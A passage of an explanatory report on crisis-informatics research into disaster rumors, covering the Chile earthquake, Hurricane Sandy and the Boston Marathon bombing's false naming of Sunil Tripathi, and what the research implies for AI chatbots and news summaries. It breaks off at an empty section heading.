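# What Research on Disaster Rumors Implies for AI News Systems

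## What rumors are, and how AI news systems work

Crisis informatics is the study of how people and organizations use information technology during disasters, attacks and other emergencies, and much of it concerns rumor. In the first hours after a bombing or an earthquake, people want to know what happened, who did it and whether they are safe, and claims circulate before anyone has checked them. From about 2010, researchers could follow such claims post by post on Twitter (now X), and they measured how rumors start, how fast they spread and how often anybody corrects them. Their best-known case is the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, after which users wrongly named a missing student, Sunil Tripathi, as a suspect.

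People caught up in an event can now also ask chatbots, search engines and assistants inside social networks about it. These systems give written answers while the event is still going on, and some of those answers have included false names too. Judging how much of the research on crowds applies to these systems requires some knowledge of how rumors work and how the software produces an answer.

### Rumor and misinformation

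A rumor is a claim that circulates before anyone has verified it. It may turn out to be true or false, or it may never be settled. In *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, the psychologists DiFonzo and Bordia (2007) define rumors by their weak evidence, so a rumor can still be correct. In the week after the atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, some people said the Allies had sprayed a fine gasoline mist over the city. Others said, correctly, that the bomb drew its energy from splitting small particles. Both explanations were rumors. Claims from official sources can also be rumors. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media reported rape and killing in New Orleans based on statements by the mayor and the police chief that later turned out to be unsubstantiated.

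Misinformation is a claim that is false, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. If someone did, it is usually called disinformation. Calling a claim a rumor means only that it is unverified at the time, while calling it misinformation requires knowing that it is false, which often isn't possible until later. *Rumors Have Rules* (American Scientist, 2024), by a University of Washington team with over a decade of research on online rumors, explains why the team switched to "misinformation" in 2016 and back to "rumor" in 2022. The team was tracking claims about elections as they appeared, and it could call something a rumor before working out whether it was true or who had started it. A researcher or official who calls a claim misinformation loses credibility if it proves true.

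A correction is a message that denies or disproves a rumor. Since some rumors are true, some corrections are mistaken.

Not everyone uses these definitions, so numbers are hard to compare across studies. Maddock, Starbird and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures*, noted that one group of computer scientists counted a statement as a rumor only if it was unverifiable or deliberately false, while another counted any information from unofficial sources, true or not.

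### Why rumors form and how they change

The modern study of rumor began in earnest during the Second World War, when the US government worried about morale. The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman described their work in a 1945 paper, reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), and in a 1947 book, *The Psychology of Rumor*. Their central idea was that rumor about a subject increases with the subject's importance to people and the ambiguity of the evidence. The book expressed this as R ~ i × a, where R is the amount of rumor, i is importance and a is ambiguity. Because the two factors are multiplied, a subject produces no rumor if nobody cares about it or if the facts are plain.

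Pearl Harbor was high on both counts. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman surveyed about 200 college students, and 68% thought American losses there had been greater than the official report stated. President Roosevelt denied the rumors on the radio three days later. When Allport and Postman questioned a similar group on February 25, about two thirds of those who had missed the speech believed the rumors, compared with roughly 44% of those who had heard or read it. The difference is large, but students who followed a presidential speech may already have been more willing to trust the government.

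Allport and Postman ran an experiment to see how a story changes as people retell it. Someone described a picture on a screen to a person who could not see it, giving about twenty details. That person told the next, and so on through six or seven people. About 70% of the details were gone after five or six retellings, with most of the loss at the start. Allport and Postman called this leveling. The details that survived became more prominent, which they called sharpening. For example, the odd word "remonstrating" lasted through one whole chain, and one large man became "four". The surviving details also shifted to fit what people expected, which they called assimilation. A Red Cross truck loaded with explosives was later described as carrying medical supplies, and in more than half of the runs with one picture, a razor moved from a white man's hand to a Black man's in the retelling.

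Allport and Postman concluded that a rumor is never a valid guide to belief or conduct. They also listed the artificial conditions in their laboratory experiments: subjects were trying to be accurate, had an audience, passed the story on at once, had no personal stake in it and could not ask the teller questions. Allport and Postman argued that all of these conditions except the ban on questions made the laboratory version more accurate than real rumor.

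The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, who had studied rumor among Japanese Americans in wartime internment camps, treated rumor as a group activity. *Improvised News* (Shibutani, 1966) describes it as what people produce when they need news and the usual channels fail to supply it, for example because of censorship or a flood that cuts the phone lines. People pool what they have seen or heard, discard what doesn't fit and settle on the most plausible account. Later writers call this process collective sensemaking, in which a group pieces together an explanation of an uncertain event from partial evidence. In RIT's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them*, DiFonzo says it happens when people "try to figure out the truth with other people".

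According to Shibutani, retelling does not necessarily make a story worse. His encyclopedia entry *Rumor* cites field studies that support this. Theodore Caplow found that many reports among American soldiers in the South Pacific became more accurate as they spread, because the men checked what they heard and stopped listening to people who had been wrong before. Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick planted a rumor in a girls' school and found no distortion. Warren Peterson and Noel Gist studied talk about a murder and found that details accumulated around the central theme instead of dropping away.

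Different conditions explain much of the conflict with Allport and Postman. Subjects in the experiment heard one version, once, and could not question anyone, whereas soldiers could ask questions, compare several versions and remember who was reliable. Shibutani held that when excitement is mild, people judge reports critically and usually end up close to the truth. When it is intense, as in a catastrophe, he thought they become less critical and act on reports they would otherwise question. Most disaster rumors spread when excitement is intense.

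The 1947 formula became famous and drew much criticism. Shibutani agreed that it identified the right variables but noted that nobody had demonstrated the relationship between them. According to an overview in the magazine Arts & Opinion, Allport and Postman adapted the formula from a 1938 study of how people make predictions, not from research on rumor. Importance proved hard to measure, and the formula left out emotion. The psychologist Ralph Rosnow later revised the theory to treat rumor as a response to anxiety as well as uncertainty.

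*How Idle is Idle Talk?* (Donovan, 2007), a history of rumor research, reviews work from the 1970s in which plentiful news created ambiguity because outlets contradicted one another. In that work, people also talked themselves into doubt when there was little cause for it. Donovan's example is the 1969 rumor that Paul McCartney had died three years earlier. The case also fits poorly with Shibutani's account, because believers and skeptics held to their positions instead of pooling what they knew.

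Researchers who study social media have mostly borrowed from both traditions. The University of Washington team's checklist for predicting which rumors will spread takes uncertainty and significance from Allport and Postman and low trust in official information from Shibutani. It adds newer factors, such as repetition and how easily people can join in. Fewer studies have tested leveling online. Turenne (2018), in *The rumour spectrum*, compared the wording of rumor tweets from one period to the next and found changes of the kind Allport and Postman described. That evidence is thin because it comes from four rumors and a little over 2,300 tweets, and two of the rumors were old hoaxes, one that lemons cure cancer and the other that typing a PIN backwards summons the police.

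### How crisis informatics studies rumors

Hagar coined the term "crisis informatics" in 2007, according to *Crisis Informatics* (Reuter and Kaufhold, 2023). The field covers a lot besides rumor, including volunteers who draw maps online and tools that help emergency services filter messages. Leysia Palen and Kenneth Anderson, two of its leading researchers, wrote that its central tenet is that people in disasters use their own technology in creative ways to cope with uncertainty. This resembles Shibutani's view that people use rumor to make sense of uncertain situations.

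Researchers usually study rumors in three stages, as Maddock and colleagues did in their Boston study. They first recorded tweets containing "blast", "boston", "bomb", "explosion" or "marathon" for a week, collecting 10.6 million from 4.7 million accounts. They then looked for rumors, mainly by noticing which hashtags appeared together, and wrote a narrow search for each one. For example, to find tweets claiming that a woman had died just before her boyfriend could propose, they searched for "propos" or "marry" together with "girl" or "woman".

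The last stage is coding, in which people read the posts and label each by its stance toward the rumor. An earlier study of the 2010 Chile earthquake labeled tweets as confirming or denying, and the common scheme of affirm, deny and neutral adds a category for posts that do neither. Maddock and colleagues used finer labels. They divided affirming posts into those that stated the rumor as fact, speculated in its favor, or passed it on with a hedge such as "not confirmed", and denying posts into those that questioned the rumor or flatly corrected it. The remaining posts were neutral or unrelated. Two people coded every distinct tweet, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 70% to 90% of tweets, depending on the rumor. They agreed much more often when the researchers merged the finer labels into broad ones, because telling a speculation from a hedge is hard even for trained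 readers.

The method misses any post that lacks the keywords. It is also weakest in a rumor's earliest period, because researchers usually start collecting only once they hear of the event. Maddock and colleagues began collecting more than two and a half hours after the bombs went off, and they dropped two of their six rumors because more than half of the data was missing.

### How an AI news system produces an answer

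An AI news system is software that uses a language model to answer questions about the news or summarize it. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives.

AI news systems come in four main forms. Chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, answer questions in a running conversation. Search summaries, such as Google's AI Overviews, appear on the results page alongside the ordinary links. Notification summaries condense the alerts that news apps send to a phone. In-thread assistants, of which Grok on X is the best known, reply in a public conversation when a user tags them, so everyone reading the thread sees the answer.

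Suppose that an hour after a shooting, someone asks a chatbot who did it. The system first determines whether to run a search. The model's training text predates the shooting, so without a search the answer can only come from older material. Some companies withhold the answer at this point. Google restricts AI Overviews for searches about breaking news in the UK and shows a row of news stories instead, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). AI Overviews still appear for background questions about the same events.

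If the system does search, it usually turns the question into one or more short queries and sends them to a search index. The index contains only the pages that the company's crawlers have reached and are allowed to use. The BBC, for example, tells AI companies not to scrape its site and has threatened legal action against those that do.

The software then ranks the pages, since a search can return thousands. It sorts them by how well they match the query and often by other signals, such as how recent they are, and keeps only a few. This matters a great deal an hour after an attack, when there may be only a few relevant pages, some of them wrong. Engineers call the steps up to this point retrieval.

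In the reading step, the language model then receives the question and the text of the chosen pages, or excerpts from it, but nothing that the ranking left out. The model compresses this input into an answer. Three reports that disagree may become one sentence, and a phrase like "police have not confirmed" may be dropped. This looks a lot like leveling, but Allport and Postman explained leveling by human memory, and whether a model drops the same sorts of detail has to be tested separately.

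Finally, the system adds citations, usually links to some of the pages it retrieved. A link shows which page the system retrieved, but it doesn't guarantee that the sentence next to it accurately reflects the page.

The other products skip or change some of these steps. A notification summary needs no search because its input is the alerts already on the phone. An in-thread assistant may use the surrounding posts as input, and during a crisis those posts may themselves be rumors.

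For settled facts, a chatbot's accuracy seems to depend more on retrieval than on writing. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC stories in February 2026. They traced 38.8% of the wrong answers to a failure to find relevant pages and another 32.7% to answering from a different source on the same topic. When a chatbot did find a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer. But the BBC had already published the answer to each question. Early in a crisis there may be no correct page to find, and then accuracy depends much more on what the system writes when its sources are poor.

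The same audit found large differences in citations. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%. Suzgun and Zou attribute these differences to scraping policy and licensing at least as much as to search quality. People who ask different chatbots about the same event may therefore get answers based on quite different reporting.

### How many people get news this way

The best current figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The share of respondents who use AI chatbots for news in a given week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, and 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. According to Stanford HAI, about one in ten US adults gets news from chatbots at least sometimes.

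Far more people still get news through older channels. Across the 48 markets, 54% of people use social media and video networks for news, 52% use television and 51% use news organizations' own websites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

Chatbot news users most commonly ask follow-up questions about a story, which 42% report doing. Getting the latest news comes next at 35%, and 33% ask the chatbot to judge whether a source is reliable. Users are also more likely to trust news from chatbots, with 44% doing so compared with 17% of non-users. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. More than half of users therefore click through less often, and people tend to overstate such habits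 in surveys.

These numbers cover standalone chatbots. By March 2026 Google had rolled out AI Overviews in every surveyed market except France. People who read one while looking up the background to a story may not count it as getting news from AI, so the share who read AI-written news in some form is probably well above 10%.

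## 2010 to 2012: the idea that the crowd corrects itself

The hope that online crowds expose false rumors is older than the research on Twitter. After a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, Facebook users set up more than 500 groups about the shooting, and in some of them friends and relatives worked out who had died. The sociologist Jeannette Sutton told ITBusiness.ca that the information was "incredibly accurate" and that people kept correcting it. A researcher who studied the lists of the dead recalled in Government Technology that the team never saw a wrong name.

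*Collective intelligence in disaster* (2008) describes the case. The people making the lists drew on their own networks of friends and classmates, and anyone who added a name had to explain how they knew. By contrast, most people tweeting about an earthquake are strangers to one another, and nobody has to give a source.

### The Chile earthquake study

A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off the coast of Chile at 3:34 a.m. on February 27, 2010, and a tsunami reached the shore minutes later. Nearly 560 people died. In *Twitter under crisis* (2010), Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo asked whether Twitter users had treated true and false claims about the disaster differently. They described the data again, with full counts, in *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (2013).

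They collected all tweets from February 27 to March 2 that came from accounts in Santiago's time zone or contained a relevant keyword, such as #terremotochile or the name of an affected town. This gave them 4,727,524 tweets from 716,344 users. That total is often quoted, but the main result rests on fewer than 3,000 tweets found by searching that pool.

To find claims, the researchers read samples of the tweets and drew on their own knowledge of the disaster. They considered only claims that roughly 1,000 or more tweets concerned and that a reliable outside source had confirmed or refuted. They chose seven true claims, such as the closure of Santiago's airport, and seven false ones, such as the death of the artist Ricardo Arjona. For each claim they ran a keyword search, removed identical retweets and labeled the remaining 42 to 700 tweets by hand as affirming, denying or questioning the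 claim. They set aside tweets that were unrelated or unclear.

| Claim | Affirm | Deny | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricardo Arjona has died | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| Tsunami warning in Valparaíso | 45 | 605 | 27 |
| Large water tower broken in Rancagua | 62 | 38 | 20 |
| Footballer Gary Medel's cousin is a victim | 44 | 34 | 2 |
| Looting in some districts of Santiago | 218 | 2 | 20 |
| The vessel *Huáscar* is missing | 54 | 66 | 63 |
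| Villarrica volcano has become active | 55 | 79 | 76 |
| All seven false rumors | 502 | 836 | 216 |
| All seven true claims | 1,123 | 4 | 30 |

Users denied or questioned the claim in 68% of the labeled tweets about false rumors, compared with 3% of those about true claims. Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo concluded that "the Twitter community works like a collaborative filter of information". They proposed that Twitter apps warn readers when many users are questioning a claim.

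Later researchers usually compare studies by the misinformation-to-correction ratio, the number of messages repeating a false rumor divided by the number correcting it. They put the ratio for Chile at about 1:1, although the table lists 502 affirming tweets and 836 denials. Of those denials, 605 concern the Valparaíso tsunami warning. Without that rumor, there are 457 affirming tweets and 231 denials, a ratio of about 2:1. Affirming tweets outnumbered denials for four of the seven rumors.

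The contrast between true and false claims still holds, since users denied or questioned the other six rumors in 48% of tweets. It is weakest for the looting rumor, which 218 tweets affirmed and two denied. Looters really had broken into a supermarket in Concepción, and users affirmed that report in much the same way. A crowd may have little reason to doubt a false claim that resembles true ones.

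Because the researchers dropped identical retweets, a false tweet that 500 people had passed on counted the same as a denial that nobody had passed on. The table gives the number of different tweets on each side and is little help in judging how far either side spread. The counts also combine four days, so they don't show whether users doubted a rumor before or after an official denial. The study included only claims that a reliable source had settled, so it left out rumors that nobody resolved.

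In one case, true reports of a tsunami at Iloca and Duao spread on Twitter while the government ignored them. An official denial at that point would have been a mistaken correction.

The "half" figure reached the public without these qualifications. In the Wall Street Journal's *Twitter After a Disaster* (2010), Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported that about half of the tweets about false rumors denied them. A commenter on the iRevolutions blog post *Veracity of tweets during a major crisis* (2010) was glad that users had criticized the rumors, but pointed out that the Chile data did not cover rumors started on purpose.

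### Teaching a program to judge credibility

If users react differently to false claims than to true ones, a program might be able to detect the difference. In *Information Credibility on Twitter*, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2011) built a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new ones.

They started with more than 2,500 topics from 2010, each a set of tweets sharing keywords that had suddenly become common. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, marked a sample of topics as news or chat. A first classifier, trained on those labels, picked out 747 news topics. Workers then read ten tweets and a one-sentence summary for each news topic and rated how credible the topic was. Seven people rated each topic, and five had to agree on a label.

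The second classifier was designed to separate the 306 topics rated "almost certainly true" from the 302 rated false or likely false. It used features such as how many tweets contained links, question marks or emotional words, how much the users had tweeted before, and how the retweets branched out. It classified 86% of the topics correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Topics with few links, or whose users had tweeted little, tended to have low ratings. So did topics with many question marks, which fits the Chile result.

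Nobody checked whether the stories were true. Castillo and colleagues said that by credibility they meant believability, so their classifier predicted what people would believe after reading ten tweets. The rating scale made the labels even less reliable. In a trial round, workers chose "likely to be true" for almost everything, so the researchers removed that option. Workers who thought a story was probably true then had to call it almost certainly true, call it likely false or say they couldn't decide. Many of the 302 topics labeled "false" were probably accurate news.

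When Castillo and colleagues redesigned the classifier and tested it on 288 topics in 2013, its accuracy fell to about 60%. Its accuracy was higher, about 75%, when it used only tweets from before each topic's first burst of activity. It is odd for a classifier to improve with less evidence, which suggests that the results depended a lot on which topics were in the test.

They also tested the classifier on the Chile tweets, using 30 groups of news tweets that people who knew the disaster had labeled true or false. It was right about 27 of the 30 but caught only one of the three false groups. A program that called everything true would also have been right about 27. This is a common problem in testing rumor detectors. Most news is true, so a detector can have high overall accuracy and still fail on the few false stories it is meant to catch.

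The paper was still influential. In 2021 the International World Wide Web Conference Committee gave it a Test of Time Award for recognizing early that misinformation on social media was worth studying.

### Hurricane Sandy and @comfortablysmug

By 2012 the idea of a self-correcting crowd had support from outside Chile. The Guardian had worked with researchers on 2.6 million tweets about the 2011 riots in England, tracing seven rumors, including one that animals had escaped from London Zoo. According to Poynter's *Guardian: Twitter dispels rumors just as well as it propagates them*, they concluded that Twitter could spread rumors but also dispel them, often within two or three hours, particularly when the counter-evidence was strong.

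Hurricane Sandy hit New Jersey and New York on the evening of October 29, 2012. Around 8 p.m., @comfortablysmug, an anonymous account with about 6,000 followers, falsely claimed that flooding had been confirmed at the New York Stock Exchange, writing, "The trading floor is flooded under more than 3 feet of water." The account also falsely claimed that Governor Andrew Cuomo was trapped in Manhattan and that the power company Con Edison was shutting off all electricity there.

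Con Edison replied on Twitter almost immediately, according to Rappler. The stock exchange took longer. Its staff learned of the flood rumor during an evening meeting, more than an hour after it appeared on Twitter, according to HeraldNet's *Fake storm reports fuel rumors about Wall Street* (2012). This delay is the correction lag, the time between the spread of a false rumor and its correction. More than 600 accounts retweeted the claim, and CNN and the Weather Channel broadcast it.

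The claim reached television indirectly. CNN's forecaster said he had seen it in a National Weather Service online chat. The Washington Post's weather editor had seen it in a tweet by a Weather Channel reporter, who cited the Weather Service. By then a tweet from an anonymous account looked like information from a government agency, and several professionals who trusted one another had passed it on without calling the exchange.

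BuzzFeed soon identified the account's owner as Shashank Tripathi, a hedge fund investor who was managing a congressional campaign. He apologized the next evening and resigned from the campaign, according to The Forward's *Twitter Proves Mettle in Sandy, Despite Hoaxes*. (Sunil Tripathi, the student falsely accused after the Boston bombing, is a different person.)

Many commentators thought the episode showed Twitter working well. BuzzFeed's John Herrman called the site a "truth machine", and its editor, Ben Smith, said lies "get slapped down really fast". Jeff Sonderman, in Poynter's *Hurricane Sandy tests Twitter's information immune system*, compared corrections to antibodies. These were impressions from people who spent the storm on Twitter among journalists, with no counts of false tweets or corrections.

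The corrections they described also came largely from people in a good position to know, rather than from hundreds of ordinary users noticing that something sounded wrong. Con Edison and the stock exchange could check their own buildings, and Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic collected popular storm photos and labeled them real, fake or unverified. This kind of correction took up the time of organizations that were busy with a hurricane, and it works only for claims that somebody can check quickly. After the Boston bombing, no member of the public could check who the suspects were.

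### Who spread the fake pictures

Photos of sharks in flooded streets and of a storm cloud over the Statue of Liberty also circulated during Sandy. In *Faking Sandy*, Gupta, Lamba and colleagues (2013) studied how such pictures spread. They started from about 1.8 million tweets containing "sandy" and "hurricane", then used press lists, mainly the Guardian's, to find links to eight fake images. Those links appeared in 10,350 tweets from 10,215 users.

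About 86% of the tweets were retweets, and 90% of the retweets traced back to 30 users. The pictures had been on Twitter for about 12 hours before a handful of accounts caused a sudden jump in sharing. So a false picture's success depended heavily on whether one of a few accounts shared it.

Gupta and colleagues also compared who retweeted whom with who followed whom. Only 11% of the retweet links ran between a user and someone that user followed. They concluded that in a crisis people pass on tweets they find through search or trending topics. But Twitter's data credited each retweet to the original author, so someone who retweeted a picture after seeing a friend's retweet would appear to have got it from a stranger. The true share that spread through followers is probably higher.

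They then trained a classifier to tell tweets with fake images from tweets with real ones. It was right 97% of the time when it used the tweets' text and format, but only 53% to 56% of the time when it used information about the users alone, which is little better than guessing. Gupta and colleagues warned that the high score may come from the many near-identical tweets in the data. A classifier that is trained on one retweet and tested on another copy of the same tweet only has to recognize the copy. They didn't test their classifier on images it had never seen.

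They also didn't measure corrections. They counted every tweet that contained one of the links, so a person who linked to the shark photo to say it was fake would count as spreading it.

### Who saw the correction

All of these researchers worked from tweets, which don't show who read them. If an account with 100,000 followers posts a false claim and ten accounts with 200 followers each deny it, a count of tweets shows ten corrections for one false claim. But up to 100,000 followers could have seen the claim, and at most 2,000 could have seen the denials. The researchers couldn't tell how many people in Chile saw a false rumor without seeing anyone dispute it, which matters most when people are deciding whether to leave their homes.

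The Sandy rumors raised the same problem beyond Twitter. CNN corrected its flood report on the air, but some viewers had presumably switched off by then. Techdirt's *Hurricane Sandy, Twitter Fact-Checking, And The Impact Of False Information* quotes Herrman himself acknowledging that a correction on Twitter would not stop a rumor from spreading on Facebook. Tripathi began deleting his storm tweets on Tuesday afternoon, which kept new readers from seeing them but did not correct them for earlier readers. Sonderman suggested that Twitter build a corrections system.

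The US Federal Emergency Management Agency published its own corrections to rumors about Hurricane Sandy instead of relying on the crowd. Within a week of the storm, it had opened a "rumor control" page on its website, according to SiliconANGLE's *FEMA Launches RUMOR CONTROL To Dispel Sandy Misinformation* (2012). Such a page helps people who already doubt a claim enough to look it up.

Counting retweets better measures how far a rumor and its correction spread, although it still doesn't count readers. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, a study of the Boston bombing by Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, included retweets and found about 44, 18 and 5 false tweets per correction for three rumors.

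## 2013: the Boston Marathon bombing and the false naming of Sunil Tripathi

Two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon at 2:49 p.m. on April 15, 2013, killing three people and injuring 264. The authorities did not name any suspects until the morning of April 19. In the meantime, many people with no access to the investigation tried to identify the bombers.

Boston's police department asked on Twitter for footage of the finish line, and bystanders and businesses sent in more than 133,000 photos and videos, according to Boston magazine's *How the Marathon Bombings Kickstarted the Crowdsourcing of Crime Investigation*. On Reddit, a website where users post in topic forums and vote on one another's comments, people organized pizza and water for survivors and kept a shared list of who was safe, according to Tapia, LaLone and Kim's *Run Amok* (2014).

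Other users tried to find the bombers themselves. In a Reddit forum called findbostonbombers and on the message board 4chan, they searched crowd pictures for suspicious-looking people with backpacks. Some of their picks reached the press. That week the New York Post put two teenage runners on its front page under the headline "Bag Men", though neither had anything to do with the attack. According to GBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013), investigators released photos of the real suspects partly to tamp down such rumors.

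### The night of April 18

At about 5:10 p.m. on Thursday, April 18, the FBI published grainy photos of two men, labeled Suspect 1 and Suspect 2, and asked the public to identify them.

Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, had been missing since March 16. His family had set up a Facebook page called "Help Us Find Sunil Tripathi", hoping he would look himself up on a library computer and find loving messages. The page had many recent photos, so anyone who wondered whether he was Suspect 2 had pictures to compare.

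Accounts differ on who first made the connection. In *Should Reddit Be Blamed for the Spreading of a Smear?* (New York Times Magazine, 2013), Jay Caspian Kang writes that a Reddit user posted side-by-side pictures within minutes of the FBI's release. Starbird and colleagues, who worked mainly from tweets, point to a former high school classmate who noted a resemblance on Twitter at 7:39 p.m., shortly before a Reddit thread took up the idea. Several people may have noticed the resemblance independently. Some Reddit users objected, and Nextgov's *How Reddit Fueled the Scanner-Happy Media to Out Innocent Boston 'Suspects'* (2013) quotes one who wrote, "Leave the missing guy alone."

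By 8 p.m. angry messages were appearing on the family's page. At 8:15 an ABC News reporter phoned Sunil's brother, Ravi, and asked whether he had seen the photos of Suspect 2. As the threats increased, the family called their FBI contact in Providence, who told them that nobody in his office believed Sunil was the suspect. Few people were better placed to correct the rumor, but the public did not hear what he had said.

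The family closed the page around 11 p.m. because they feared Sunil would read the messages and harm himself. Sasha Stone, who ran a Hollywood awards website, had tweeted a link to it at 10:56, and seven minutes later she tweeted that it was gone. Several journalists then began to post guarded suspicions, reasoning that the family must have closed the page because they recognized Sunil in the FBI's photos.

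Around the same time, news broke that someone had shot and killed a police officer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Police chased the real suspects to the suburb of Watertown, and people across the country listened to police radio online and posted transcripts on Reddit and Twitter. Some reporters found these useful. Marcus DiPaola, a freelance photojournalist, told the Columbia Journalism Review's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015) that he used the transcripts to find an FBI search in progress. He also posted advice on Reddit about what it was unethical to share, including suspects' names.

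An officer read out a surname over the radio, spelling it "M as in Mike, Mulugeta". A listener wrote this down as "Mike Mulugeta". The name had nothing to do with the bombing. At 2:43 a.m. on April 19, a Twitter user named Greg Hughes posted that both suspects had been identified on the police scanner as Mike Mulugeta and Sunil Tripathi.

Virginia Tech's *#BostonBombing* reports that Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic later searched the scanner recordings and found Mulugeta's name but not Tripathi's. Many of the amateur investigators he interviewed said they had heard Tripathi's name. Madrigal acknowledged that the recordings might be incomplete, and where Hughes got the name remains unknown. People who had been listening would have recognized Mulugeta's name in Hughes's tweet, which may have made Tripathi's easier to believe.

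Seven minutes after Hughes's tweet, Kevin Galliford, a journalist at a Hartford television station, posted the same claim, and his followers and others retweeted it more than 1,000 times within minutes. Andrew Kaczynski of BuzzFeed passed it to his 81,000 followers and added that Reddit had been right about the missing student. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Poisoning the Well* reports that the hacker collective Anonymous and NBC's Luke Russert also repeated it. Madrigal concluded that Hughes's tweet had probably started the spread. As with the rumor of a flooded trading floor during Hurricane Sandy, a claim from an obscure account gained authority when professionals repeated it.

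At 5:16 a.m. another NBC reporter, Pete Williams, announced that Tripathi was not a suspect. Speculation still continued on Twitter, according to Philadelphia magazine's *Times Examines How Reddit Smeared Missing Philly Student as Boston Bomber*. At about 6:40, roughly four hours after Hughes's tweet, the FBI and news outlets named the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. This was an official confirmation, a statement by the responsible authority that settles a claim for most people. Tamerlan had died after the shootout in Watertown, and police arrested Dzhokhar that evening.

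Some published times for that night are unreliable. Starbird and colleagues print the tweets by Hughes and Galliford as 2:43 and 2:50 "pm", although their own counts show the surge before 3 a.m. The New York Times Magazine corrected Kang's article, which had said a BuzzFeed reporter first tweeted about the missing Facebook page at midnight. The reporter was in the Pacific time zone, and it was 3 a.m. in Boston. The error made him appear to have raised suspicion well before the scanner claim, but he posted after it.

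### The Tripathi family

Sangeeta Tripathi, Sunil's sister, received 58 calls from the media between 3 a.m. and 4:11 a.m. Their mother wanted to answer each one in case it was Sunil. Journalists from the Associated Press, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters called the family, and a reporter from the website Talking Points Memo left a voicemail that stated the scanner claim as fact. News trucks came to the house.

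Afterward the family returned every journalist's call and said they were still looking for Sunil. They reopened the Facebook page, and thousands of people posted photos of messages to him written on their hands. On April 23 members of a university rowing crew found his body in the water in Providence. He had died by suicide on March 16, the day he disappeared and a month before the bombing.

Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, had publicly apologized the day before, blaming "online witch hunts and dangerous speculation". Reddit shut down findbostonbombers, and the forum's creator called it a mistake, according to BuzzFeed News' *Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"*.

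### What Starbird and colleagues counted

Starbird and colleagues chose the Tripathi rumor as one of three for their 2014 study, to learn whether the crowd corrects itself, as the study of the Chile earthquake had suggested. They used the 10.6 million Boston tweets already described, collected from 5:25 p.m. on April 15 to 5:09 p.m. on April 21. About 56% were retweets.

The researchers found the rumors through hashtags. Tweets with #prayforboston contained a story that a young girl had died running the marathon. #falseflag, which appeared in a cluster of political hashtags, accompanied claims that the US government was behind the attack. The researchers selected three rumors that had turned out to be false.

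The researchers then labeled every distinct tweet as misinformation, correction or other (unrelated or unclear). They gave all copies of a tweet the same label, so their counts included retweets, unlike those in the Chile study.

| Rumor | Search words | Tweets found | Misinformation | Corrections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died running the marathon | "girl" and "running" | 93,353 | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44:1 |
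| The bombing was a false flag | "navy seal", "blackwater", "black ops", or "craft" with "security" | 4,525 | 3,793 | 212 | 18:1 |
| Sunil Tripathi was a bomber | "Sunil" or "Tripathi" | 29,416 | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5:1 |

The girl rumor grew out of a true report. At about 6:30 p.m. on the day of the bombing, NBC News announced that an eight-year-old spectator had died. At 7:15 a Twitter user wrote that the victim was a girl who was running the marathon, and at 7:21 another user added a picture of a girl in a race. Starbird and colleagues think the first user was mistaken and the second was lying. The second tweet got only 33 retweets in their data, but other people soon wrote their own versions. Altogether there were 3,275 distinct tweets, each copied or retweeted about 28 times on average. In one version, according to *Broker Bots* (2014), the girl attended Sandy Hook, the elementary school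 where a gunman had killed 20 children four months earlier, and was running in memory of the victims.

Corrections of the girl rumor peaked within about the same hour as the rumor itself, which suggests that people were reacting to it. On a logarithmic scale, the two mostly rose and fell together, with corrections often a little behind, but there were far fewer corrections. The rumor continued at a low rate after the corrections stopped.

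The false-flag rumor began with photos of two men at the marathon who wore matching clothes and carried dark backpacks. A logo on one man's cap led some users to say the men were Navy SEALs. Others later said they worked for Blackwater or Craft International, two private security companies. The rumor peaked early, continued at a low level and was growing again when data collection ended, after the police had arrested Dzhokhar Tsarnaev.

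The Tripathi rumor spread in a much shorter time. From 8 p.m. to 2 a.m., people posted about one to three tweets a minute linking him to the bombing, most of them speculative. After the claim about the scanner, the number of false tweets jumped from 40 between 2:40 and 2:50 a.m. to 4,690 in the next ten minutes, which was about a fifth of all the false tweets in the sample. The volume then fell steadily.

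Corrections of the Tripathi rumor increased through the early morning. Starbird and colleagues say that corrections had begun to overtake the false tweets before the FBI named the Tsarnaevs, and that the naming ended the rumor within a few hours. Corrections continued long afterward, as people discussed the lessons of the episode.

This is the study's best evidence that the crowd corrected itself, but there is another possible explanation. Williams announced on NBC at 5:16 a.m. that Tripathi was not a suspect, almost an hour and a half before the official naming. If many of the corrections repeated that report, Twitter users were passing on a journalist's work, which is useful but different from spotting the error themselves. Starbird and colleagues don't identify which tweets repeated the NBC report.

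The 5:1 ratio also makes the crowd's performance during the night look better than it was, because it includes tweets that criticized the speculation only after the answer was known, too late to help the Tripathis. A ratio for the hours before 5:16 a.m. would better measure the crowd's own judgment, and it would probably be much worse.

### Why the three rumors behaved differently

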